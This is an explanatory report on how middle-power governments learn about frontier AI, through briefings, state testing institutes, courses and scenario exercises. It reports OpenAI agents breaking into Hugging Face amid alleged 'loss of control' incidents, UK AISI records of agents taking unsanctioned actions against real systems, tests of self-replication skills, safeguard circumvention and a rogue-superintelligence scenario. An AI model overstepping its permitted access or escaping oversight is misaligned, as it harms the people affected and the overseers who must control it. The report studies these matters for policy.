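# How governments without frontier AI labs build understanding of transformative AI for policy

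## What a government without a frontier lab cannot see for itself

A few companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Other governments must decide how to protect their banks and hospitals, what to require of the firms that sell the technology, and how much public money to spend on it, though their officials may never have spoken to anyone who trains a model. Those officials learn from briefings and courses, from state institutes that employ technical experts, and from specialists on loan from companies, universities or other governments. Governments and their advisers disagree about which of these should come first.

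Transformative AI is AI that would change economies, security and government on the scale of the industrial revolution. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that builds such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Because the frontier keeps moving, lawmakers who need a fixed threshold have used computing power. California, in a 2025 statute, defined a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation from verification, which means checking whether a claim about a model is true. A government that has only a company's own report needs to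 either evaluate the model itself or find a way to verify the company's claims.

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition of "middle power", and writers on AI mostly use the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object that this leaves out countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample. They instead focus on a country's position, counting those that host no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rules carry weight. Here the term loosely means an advanced or influential economy other than the United States and China.

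Britain is a borderline case because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but its parent company is American. Schwab and colleagues count Britain among their twenty middle powers. Britain comes up often because other governments copy its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a state body that tests advanced models.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but declined to put it on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published report of the model's test results, gives the reasons. Mythos Preview could, on its own, find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. Software companies can use that ability to find and fix flaws in their products, but criminals can use it to break into them. Anthropic therefore offered the model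 only to organisations that maintain important software, on terms that limit its use to cybersecurity. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's web page for the programme, lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name.

Six days later Britain's AI Security Institute published its own results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute tested the model on "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to exploit weaknesses in a target system to retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also used a harder test called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover.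 The researchers think it would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It did not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which centres on the control systems of industrial plant. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that exercise, so the failure is weak evidence of how it would fare against the controls themselves.

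Few governments could run tests like these. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the US National Security Agency was using the model within two weeks of the launch, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps secure infrastructure such as banks and power plants, had a briefing from Anthropic but no access, so even agencies in the lab's home country were evidently not guaranteed access. Outside the United States, UK AISI was the only government body to receive the model for safety testing, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express.

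In the first week, Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), said her agency had not yet been able to test Mythos but had gained some insight into how it works by talking to the developers (dpa, *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US*, 2026). Politico asked officials at eight national cyber agencies in Europe, and only the BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. In June, dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP 2* reported that the German federal government had at first received no access to the tool.

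The European Union waited longer still. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported in May that the European Commission had tried for weeks to get the model without success, according to a Commission spokesperson. At the end of that month, Anthropic told the Commission that it would give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported. ENISA was not testing the successor model, Mythos 5, until September. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* puts the delay at five months from the original announcement, compared with about a week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and adds that neither side has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received. Paying customers got a similar model sooner, on 9 June, when Anthropic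 launched Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Britain got access to Anthropic's model when Germany did not. The Decoder blames the lack of a European body that could deal with Anthropic on the same technical level, not unwillingness to cooperate, since the company had signed the EU's code of practice. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the EU's AI Act, told Politico that the Act's binding duties did not yet apply because Anthropic had not put the model on the European market. Both explanations may be right, but the first suggests creating an institute and the second suggests widening legal powers. Britain's access also turned out to depend on the US government, which later asked American developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release. It has since reversed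 that request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

### What a lab knows first

Anthropic's own staff had been using a first version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. During those weeks, outsiders knew only what Anthropic chose to tell them. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that the company says it briefed senior American officials, including some at CISA, before the launch. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, described a private warning to top officials about large-scale cyberattacks.

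Besides knowing which unreleased models exist, a lab has test results for versions that nobody else sees. Developers save copies of a model at various points in training, and they keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which better shows what the model could do for someone who got round them. Most of the results in Anthropic's published report are for the final version with its safeguards on. UK AISI may test models before release, but it receives no information about how the labs train them, according to The Indian Express. In late 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four independent evaluation groups what it called "deep access". This included saved copies of models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A government without such an agreement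 sees none of this unless the company volunteers it.

Labs are also the first to learn when something goes wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models. In a lawsuit since filed against OpenAI, California's attorney general alleges that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. If that number is roughly right, outside governments did not hear of most of the incidents at the time. A body that can run models itself depends less on disclosure. UK AISI, for example, recorded nineteen cases, over ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people, according to Schwab and colleagues.

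How much AI already speeds up the labs' own research is the hardest thing to see from outside, and it bears directly on how soon transformative AI might arrive. Anthropic's threshold for concern is AI that compresses two years of progress into one. The company found that Mythos Preview had improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend, but attributed the extra gain to causes other than AI-accelerated research. It concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, though "with less confidence than for any prior model". Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's employees and a comparison of the model with its researchers and engineers. An official in Ottawa or Seoul can read the conclusion but cannot question the staff or look at their work.

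In December 2026 the same problem arose in cryptography, the mathematics that protects card payments and passport data. Three American security bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat to the systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others urged organisations to change to newer forms of encryption as soon as possible. The Standard's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* reports that Cloudflare's chief executive wrote that his company "were briefed on something" and could not yet give all the details. Allied governments may have learned more in private, but a ministry in another country could not tell from the public statements what was broken.

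### Three questions for policy

It helps to separate three questions that officials tend to face at once: what AI systems can do now, how fast that is changing, and what it means for their country's economy, security and law.

Judging what an AI system can do takes technical expertise, even when someone else has published the results. A minister who hears that an AI model took over a company's network will want to know how realistic that network was. In the AI Security Institute's test of Mythos Preview, the simulated network had no active defenders and lacked much of the usual defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The researchers therefore could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. They also stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), while performance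 was still improving, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better. Someone in government has to be able to weigh the network's weak security against the token limit when deciding how alarming the result is.

Measuring the speed of change also takes specialists, who have to repeat the same sort of test over years. UK AISI has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, and nobody could yet tell whether this was a new rate or a single jump, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Individual findings also went out of date quickly. An official reassured by the April result on Cooling Tower would have been wrong within about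 a month. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished that test in three attempts out of ten and The Last Ones in six, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

The labs are poorly placed to work out what all this means for a particular country. Within ten days of the Mythos announcement, the German Banking Association was going through the risks with its member banks' cyber experts, the finance ministry and other authorities, according to Reuters' *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026). Part of the worry was the banks' old computer systems. Anthropic does not know which of those systems a German savings bank still runs, how long it would take to replace them, or which authority could order the work. Bundesbank president Joachim Nagel raised a different concern, that access for a select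 few would distort competition, and asked for all relevant institutions to have the technology, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). Such questions are for regulators, ministries and firms to answer, and their staff know the country's computer systems and law but may know very little about AI.

A government still has to combine the two kinds of knowledge. Whether the result on Cooling Tower matters to an energy ministry depends on what equipment the country's power stations use, and the people who know that can seldom interpret the test.

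### Four views on what to do first

One view is that governments should first brief and train their leaders and officials, because people who underestimate the speed and scope of AI progress will not see the need for anything else. The policy writer Anton Leicht calls this underestimation the "awareness gap". A second view is that a country should build a national institute that can test models itself. Germany's National Security Council decided to do this in June 2026, with Britain's institute as an example, according to dpa-AFX. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have* (2026) represents a third view, that countries should share experts and information across borders because middle powers can achieve more together than alone. A fourth view puts access to models, bargaining power or the adoption of AI ahead of understanding. Brookings' *Middle power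 AI agency* (2026) argues along these lines that middle powers need enough capacity, choice and leverage to keep their dependence on American and Chinese AI from becoming subordination.

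## The case for briefing leaders first, and what a good briefing contains

In *The Awareness Gap*, Anton Leicht argues for starting with leaders because governments will not accept large trade-offs until their most senior people grasp how fast AI is moving. A middle power that wants to keep using the best AI needs data centres and the electricity to run them, and it may also have to make concessions to Washington. Leicht thinks the time has passed for "cheap wins", measures that improve a country's position without requiring much sacrifice from its politicians. In his view, new strategy units show some awareness, but not enough to make a government act.

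His main example is the "diffusion framework", a set of Biden administration export rules for the advanced chips used to train and run AI. The framework sorted countries into three tiers that determined how much computing power each could import. India's place in the middle tier put its plans for more computing infrastructure in doubt. The EU's members fell into different tiers, which endangered joint projects between countries in different tiers. By Leicht's account, the affected countries' top politicians gave the rules little attention and so lost the chance to bargain for exceptions. He would have expected outrage, or at least negotiation.

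He contrasts them with the United Arab Emirates, which recognised that it had the money to buy chips and the energy to run them. It negotiated a deal that the framework would have ruled out, and the Trump administration withdrew the framework.

Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, did respond publicly, with a joint statement of concern when the framework came out in January 2025. Public silence is weak evidence of ignorance, since a government that depends on American goodwill may prefer to complain in private. Few countries had enough spare money and energy to copy the Emirates, however well their leaders understood AI.

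Leicht also expected the middle powers to fall behind gradually, without any single event bad enough to make them change course. He was writing before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Germany decided to build an institute about two months after that announcement, which is evidence against his view. The evidence may be weak, because building an institute is a much smaller step than making the foreign-policy concessions he has in mind.

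Leicht mostly uses "awareness" to mean recognising that a country needs access to American AI, and he expects better-informed governments to want that access more. But a prime minister could accept everything he says about the pace of progress and still decide to regulate harder, or to spend the money on cyber defence. A briefing can correct a leader's understanding of what AI can do without settling which policy to choose.

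### Who can convince a minister

Leicht thinks outsiders are poorly placed to persuade officials. American experts and press reports can make officials aware that something is going on, he writes, but cannot make them act on it. Visits by the heads of AI labs may even do harm. Many European policymakers report that such visits left them warier of grand claims about AI, because they suspected a business interest behind the "hype". He concludes that people inside each country have to persuade its officials, with arguments that suit its politics. Allied governments can help if the message comes from officials whom their counterparts already trust, and he names the American foreign and security establishment and, to a lesser extent, Britain.

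Britain is a partial counter-example. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street, and UK AISI grew out of that meeting, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled that "the pace of development was surprising even to them". So lab executives can persuade a head of government, at least one disposed to listen. Sunak then set up a state body able to check what such executives say.

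His successors have had both kinds of source. In August 2025 the government made Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, the prime minister's AI adviser. She was to split her time between the two offices and report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). In November 2026 Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, questioned Amodei and Hassabis by himself on a Saturday and had a letter from his own institute the next day. He could ask the government's own experts whether the executives had exaggerated.

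Most countries have no such institute, but one official can still read what UK AISI publishes, find out which of the country's own systems a new result puts at risk, and brief the minister on both. That official has nothing to sell and knows things about the country that Anthropic and the British government don't.

### Four pages for a prime minister

UK AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), wrote the letter that Burnham received, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. It is dated 29 November 2026, and Downing Street released it the next day. The version on the government's website (AI Security Institute, 2026) is four pages long and deals with one subject, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI.

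Inc. Russia, a business news site, has summarised the argument. The directors drew on three years of the institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 per cent of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher's AI agents did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour working days each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet recorded any case of AI developing a new model without human involvement.

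The directors reasoned from these figures to the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable one, which builds the next. They wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also saw a danger that doesn't require recursive self-improvement. If AI produces more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and an error that those systems miss could carry over into later models. Outsiders may learn of this late, since labs now use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some.

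The directors were more certain of some claims than others. They stated as fact that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". They added that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, which does not mean the techniques will fail. They presented their main conclusion as a judgement, saying they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (AFP report in Vanguard, 2026). They also gave reasons why progress might slow, such as shortages of computing power and new training data, and acknowledged that many of their figures were the companies' own internal estimates.

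A prime minister could fairly complain that the main conclusion gives no probability. The word "could" covers both a 5 per cent chance and a 60 per cent chance, which call for different policies. The directors may not have been able to give an honest estimate, but they could have told him what would change their minds, such as what share of research done by AI without supervision would make them more worried.

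After the letter became public, not every account of it kept the hedge. Burnham read the sentence to a parliamentary committee with "highly uncertain" still in it. 10 Downing Street's press release about his appearance, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, left out the phrase. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* presented the conclusion as something that could happen "if current trends continue", which is a condition rather than an expression of doubt. Doubt has some chance of being repeated if a briefing states it in the main sentence, but very little if it is in a separate paragraph.

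As for advice, Inc. Russia mentions only one practical step, which was for the institute itself to propose draft voluntary standards for the industry within weeks. These would cover monitoring frontier models, openness about automated research and managing risk. Decisions about law and money stayed with Burnham, who told MPs the next day that he would seek an international agreement.

### Longer reports for many readers

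The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) summarises two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems in about fifty pages, for readers in government, industry and the general public. Its executive summary opens each topic with a one-sentence finding, followed by a few numbers and a pointer to the relevant chart, so a reader can stop after two pages or go on to the method. On 18 December 2025, the institute also published a factsheet to explain the report (AI Security Institute, 2025).

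The findings are much broader than the letter's. Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. Success rates rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025 on simplified tests of the skills an AI would need to copy itself to other computers, though the institute had seen no model try to do this spontaneously. Its testers found ways round the safeguards of every system they examined.

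The report says it "should not be read as a forecast", that its tests leave out some of what determines real-world impact, and that they may underestimate what models can do at their best. None of its chapters is about what governments should do. It also deliberately avoids comparing named models or companies, which makes it less useful to a ministry deciding which product to buy.

Even carefully reported figures can mislead a hurried reader. According to the summary, models exceed the institute's expert baseline by up to 60 per cent on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. But the questions were hard, and the experts, who mostly held doctorates, scored only 38 per cent on the biology set, a figure that appears thirteen pages away from the first. A score 60 per cent higher than that is about 61 per cent, so the models still got roughly two in five questions wrong.

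Something similar happened with safeguards. For certain kinds of harmful request, the report describes a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to get round the safeguards of two models released six months apart. The UK government's accompanying press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this a "40-fold improvement" between model generations. It added that every system remained vulnerable and that protection varied between companies, but a minister who read only the "improvement" might conclude that the problem was going away.

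Governments without an institute can also use the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and whose second edition came out in February 2026. It is several times as long as the Trends Report and reviews published research from around the world. More than 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations have nominated experts to its advisory panel. The nominees comment on drafts, but Bengio and the independent writers decide the content. Like the Trends Report, it does not recommend policies, but it describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may choose the wrong measures if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof.

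Few ministers will read a document of that size, so Bengio's team wrote an extended summary for policymakers. Between the two editions, the team also published two shorter updates, one in October 2025 on capabilities and their implications for risk, and one in November on safeguards and risk management. For a small country, the expert it nominated may be more useful than any of these texts, because that person has seen the arguments over the drafts and can explain to a minister which findings the experts disputed.

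### One finding, written three ways

UK AISI's estimate of how fast AI is improving at cyber tasks shows how much a writer has to change for each reader. The institute estimates the length of task that models can complete on their own, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. That length grew from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The institute put the doubling time at eight months, and later at 4.7 months.

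If the doubling time is *d* months and models can now complete tasks of length *L*, then after *t* months they can complete tasks of length

*L* × 2^(*t*/*d*).

A task length of one hour that doubles every eight months grows to 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 hours, after one year. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows to 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9 hours. After two years, the results are 8 hours and about 34 hours.

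A minister may find it easier to think in dates. Suppose that in mid-2025 models could complete tasks that take an expert an hour. If the length of task they can complete doubles every eight months, they would reach 40-hour tasks, a full working week, in early 2029. If it doubles every 4.7 months, they would reach them in summer 2027.

Now imagine a finance ministry in March 2026 that plans to keep an old payments system until 2029. Its technical staff might record the finding like this:

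> In mid-2025, the best AI model could complete some cyber tasks unaided, with a 50 per cent success rate, that experts estimated would take a human expert over an hour. In December 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of tasks the best models could complete at this success rate was doubling in at most about eight months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months. We still need to check whether both estimates used the same tasks and success rate.

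The question at the end matters, because a change in the tasks or in the required success rate can alter the doubling time without any change in the models. In a report for officials across government, the same finding could become one sentence:

In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete unaided was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with every eight months in its late 2025 estimate. It is unclear whether this pace will continue or how well the tests reflect attacks on defended networks.

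The minister needs less about the measurement and more about the payments system:

> AI can now do some hacking tasks that take an expert over an hour, though at that length it fails about half the time. In February the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of tasks AI can do doubles about every five months. We do not know if this trend will last. If it does, AI could manage week-long tasks by summer 2027, about a year and a half earlier than last year's estimate implied. You are deciding whether the payments system can wait until 2029. We advise planning for summer 2027, and will update this note in June, or sooner if a new model beats the trend.

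The last version leaves out the method and the words "upper bound", and adds a decision, a recommendation and a date for the next update. Somebody in the ministry had to supply these additions, because UK AISI does not know when the ministry plans to replace its payments system.

### What the writer has to trade off

Plain wording usually loses some precision, but often less than specialists fear. Rounding 4.7 months to five changes the one-year result from 5.9 hours to 5.3, which would not alter any decision about the payments system. Leaving out the failure rate would be worse, because "AI can do this task" sounds like "AI can do this task every time". Technical terms can also mislead ordinary readers. An "upper bound" of eight months means the true doubling time may be shorter, so eight months is the least alarming case, but the term makes it sound like the most alarming. When UK AISI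 published a new result in December 2026, its staff made the same sort of point more clearly by telling readers to treat the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling".

Ministers sometimes explain AI risks without numbers. Eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, two British ministers explained in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that the most serious attacks had long relied on "a small number of highly skilled criminals", and that new AI models were becoming able to do work that used to need rare expertise. A company director can follow this explanation at once and see why it matters to the firm, but it would be little help to an official who has to decide whether to replace a system this year or in three years.

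Whether a briefing should state a view or stay neutral depends partly on how many governments have to accept it. Countries that disagree about regulation can all sign a review of evidence, and their officials can use it at home without seeming to take a side. But if Leicht is right that leaders must be ready to make hard trade-offs, a neutral review will rarely prepare them, and someone has to give explicit advice. The adviser may then be suspected, as lab executives are, of gaining from alarm. State institutes can gain from it too. Britain's latest Budget, for example, put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of public services. The finance ministry's note handles this reasonably well by keeping the evidence and the advice on separate lines, so that the minister can accept one and reject the other.

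Publishing a briefing lets officials in Nairobi or Warsaw read for free what Britain's prime minister read a day earlier, and it lets critics check the reasoning. But UK AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous tests to prevent misuse, and advisers may leave out their frankest points if they expect the text to appear in a newspaper. Leung can advise the prime minister directly, which avoids that problem, but outsiders can't judge the advice.

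Private channels also favour some parts of the state over others. In September 2026 the UK Parliament committee inquiring into AI, business and the future of the workforce complained that UK AISI had left its July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date in the recess, when members would be away. Members of Parliament would have to vote on any new AI law, yet they were finding it harder than the prime minister to get a briefing.

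This information also goes out of date quickly. UK AISI revised its eight-month estimate about two months after it published the Trends Report. In 2026 it spent five months building a harder test, a simulated company network named Zero Energy, with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours, and the institute's staff said that the test "was solved the first time we used it", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

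Any briefing on this result should include its limits. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* explains that the network had automated defences but no security team watching it, and that the test shows what the models could do once they had access to internal systems. The Romanian site also reports that UK AISI kept raising its forecasts of cyber capability during 2026, but progress still exceeded them. If the testers cannot keep their own forecasts current, a ministry that commissions one report a year will be using outdated figures for most of the year.

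Burnham learned of the Zero Energy result before he spoke to MPs on 30 November, a day before its publication, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. A government without early access to such results can at least set expiry dates for its briefings and decide in advance which events should trigger a new one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now thinks cyber-risk assessments from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date.

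The advice in a briefing tends to stay useful longer than the figures. In response to Zero Energy, the centre told organisations to disconnect systems that do not need the internet, take old ones offline and rehearse for an attack. Peter Haigh, its deputy director for technology, said that none of this was new and that only the urgency had changed. A minister who had followed the same advice in 2025, based on figures that proved too low, would have been better prepared than one who waited for accurate figures.

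## Courses and scenario exercises for civil servants

Britain has had three prime ministers since it founded UK AISI in 2023, and anyone who briefed only the prime minister has had to start again with each new one. The officials who write options for ministers mostly stay on when the government changes, and they influence which options ministers see. If everyone drafting a ten-year plan for the tax office assumes that AI will stay about as good as it is now, even a well-briefed minister will have to choose among plans that share that assumption.

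People who argue for briefing leaders tend to argue for training officials too. In a report, the British think tank Policy Exchange urged Keir Starmer's government to put an AI minister in every department. It also called for compulsory AI training for senior officials and separate programmes for people who want a career in advanced technology, according to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*.

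Training can also prepare officials for claims that no briefing has covered yet. A minister may want advice the day after a company announces a new model. Jam Kraprayoon, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in the United States, argues in BIIA's *Southeast Asia’s AI edge lies in reading diverse risks and collective influence* that civil servants need "their own understanding of frontier AI", particularly where it affects cybersecurity, geopolitics and national resilience. Officials have to judge when to trust a system and when to challenge it, which requires more than knowing how to use a chatbot.

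### What the courses cover

Peter Wallich and a colleague developed a course at UK AISI that has reached more than 400 civil servants. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* presents it as an example of training in what frontier models can do, and in it Wallich describes demand as high. Wallich was a senior risk adviser at the institute. According to MIT's profile *Peter Wallich*, he had also dealt with frontier labs over voluntary commitments and prepared briefings for senior officials as a civil servant. Few governments have someone with that background to teach such a course, and Wallich has since left the UK government for Constellation, an American non-profit.

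Four hundred people are a tiny part of a civil service of about half a million, but they could include most of the officials who draft AI policy, or hardly any of them.

Imperial College London runs a course for civil servants of any grade who work on AI regulation, strategy or systems. Applicants need no previous training in AI or computer science, according to the college's brochure, *AI Fundamentals* (2025). The aim, according to the college's *AI Fundamentals Course*, is for officials to act as an "expert customer", which roughly means a buyer who can question a supplier's claims.

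Some parts of the syllabus that look academic have direct uses in policy. Overfitting, for example, happens when a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. An official who understands this will ask whether a company's high test score came from questions that were in the model's training data.

The course also covers pretraining, in which a developer trains a model on a huge body of text, and fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's behaviour, for instance so that it refuses dangerous requests. Understanding fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters (the numbers learned in training) so that anyone with the hardware can run them. Anyone can also fine-tune such a model again to remove the refusals, so a ministry should not treat a high refusal rate as proof that the model is safe.

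Other sessions cover AI agents, security, alignment (making a model pursue what its developers intend) and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At the end, participants present a project and discuss it with experts from industry, universities and government.

Brookings (2025) describes AI Safety Asia as a non-profit, founded in 2024, that holds meetings, does research and trains people, beginning in Southeast Asia. The non-profit organised six roundtables with officials, companies, academics and civil society, which helped shape the recommendations in Brookings' *AI Safety Governance, The Southeast Asian Way*.

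AI Safety Asia's *Building National Capacity* includes a timetable for one of the organisation's training sessions, which is for members of parliament and their staff. Four of its people, including a co-founder and the head of policy, host the session from 9.30 to 13.00, with a 15-minute break. Participants learn how large language models work and what drives their progress, then practise "jailbreaking" (getting a chatbot past its safeguards), and finally compare other countries' rules with their own. That is a lot to cover in three and a quarter hours. Participants may remember the jailbreaking most, since legislators who have done it themselves will be slower to believe that a safeguard is enough. But jailbreaking one chatbot is weak evidence of how hard it would be to jailbreak another.

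The organisation also has a 12-week pilot fellowship for junior researchers and government staff, starting with the Philippines and Indonesia, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Governance Academy*. Fellows have time to do some policy research, which isn't possible in a half-day session, but the fellowship takes junior officials away from other work for longer than many ministries would allow for senior ones.

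"AI training" for officials can mean very different things, as three courses in the Philippines in early 2026 show. In January, a United Nations training centre held a three-day course in Manila, at the Senate's request, on the trustworthy use of AI and writing prompts for daily work (APCICT's *AI Essentials for Policymakers and Civil Servants*). In February, the London School of Economics taught policymakers there about regulation, particularly bills then under consideration (LSE's *AI governance programmes*). In April, more than 180 officials from 64 agencies attended a workshop on putting AI systems into public services (Daily Tribune's *Gov’t pushes practical AI adoption training*, 2026). The January and April courses could make an official much quicker at using AI without teaching them how to judge a company's claims about its next model.

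Training for diplomats has a different emphasis. In December 2025, Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, ran a four-day online course for officials from Southeast Asian governments (Clingendael, 2026). The course covered civil and military AI governance, disinformation and the use of AI in diplomacy. This is useful for negotiating texts on AI, though negotiators may still need a colleague who can tell whether a text describes the technology correctly.

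Many of these teachers come from abroad, perhaps partly because there are too few at home. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that many universities in Africa, Asia and Latin America lack specialist staff, current curricula and advanced computing equipment for teaching AI.

Outside teachers can have interests of their own. The April workshop's main organiser was the US-ASEAN Business Council, whose members include American companies that sell AI. British Foreign Office staff helped adapt the LSE sessions to local needs, and Britain has a stake in how other countries regulate. AI Safety Asia's learning goals refer to drivers of AI progress "that necessitate immediate legislative action", but legislators might prefer to decide for themselves whether such action is needed. These interests and assumptions don't make the teaching wrong, but a ministry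 would do well to take courses from more than one source.

### A day of scenarios in Ottawa

A course can explain how AI works now, but officials also have to plan for systems that do not exist yet. They can practise this in scenario exercises, where they work through an imagined future and discuss what they would do. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise in Ottawa on AI and national security. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which allowed them to repeat what they heard but not to reveal who had said it.

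The organisers sent out a background paper in advance. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, builds its scenarios from three uncertainties about 2030. The first is how capable AI will be, with five levels ranging from a stall at about the present level to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at most or all mental work. The second is whether people will be able to control the systems reliably. The third is whether there will be many developers at the frontier, only a few, or a single one far ahead. Together these give 30 combinations (5 × 2 × 3), too many to cover in one day.

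The organisers kept five scenarios. They favoured extreme cases because these are harder and governments tend to neglect them. They left out AI at roughly human level because its owner could run many copies at high speed, which they expected to lead to superintelligence almost at once. In two of the scenarios, people can control a superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think this highly unlikely in so short a time, but included it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

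| Scenario for 2030 | Assumption | Some of the participants' worries |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI is little more capable than now, but more reliable and in wide use | Reliance on a few systems, easier crime, unrest over lost jobs |
| Precarious Precipice | AI outperforms people at many computer tasks and may be one breakthrough from human level | Loss of human expertise, distrust of information, arms races |
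| Hypercompetition | Companies or rival states control two or more superintelligences | Weak oversight of companies, cyberwar, pre-emptive attacks |
| Hyperpower | One company or state controls the only superintelligence | Nuclear war to stop its owner, lasting rule by a small group |
| Rogue ASI | Nobody can control the superintelligence | Human extinction, events too fast for governments |

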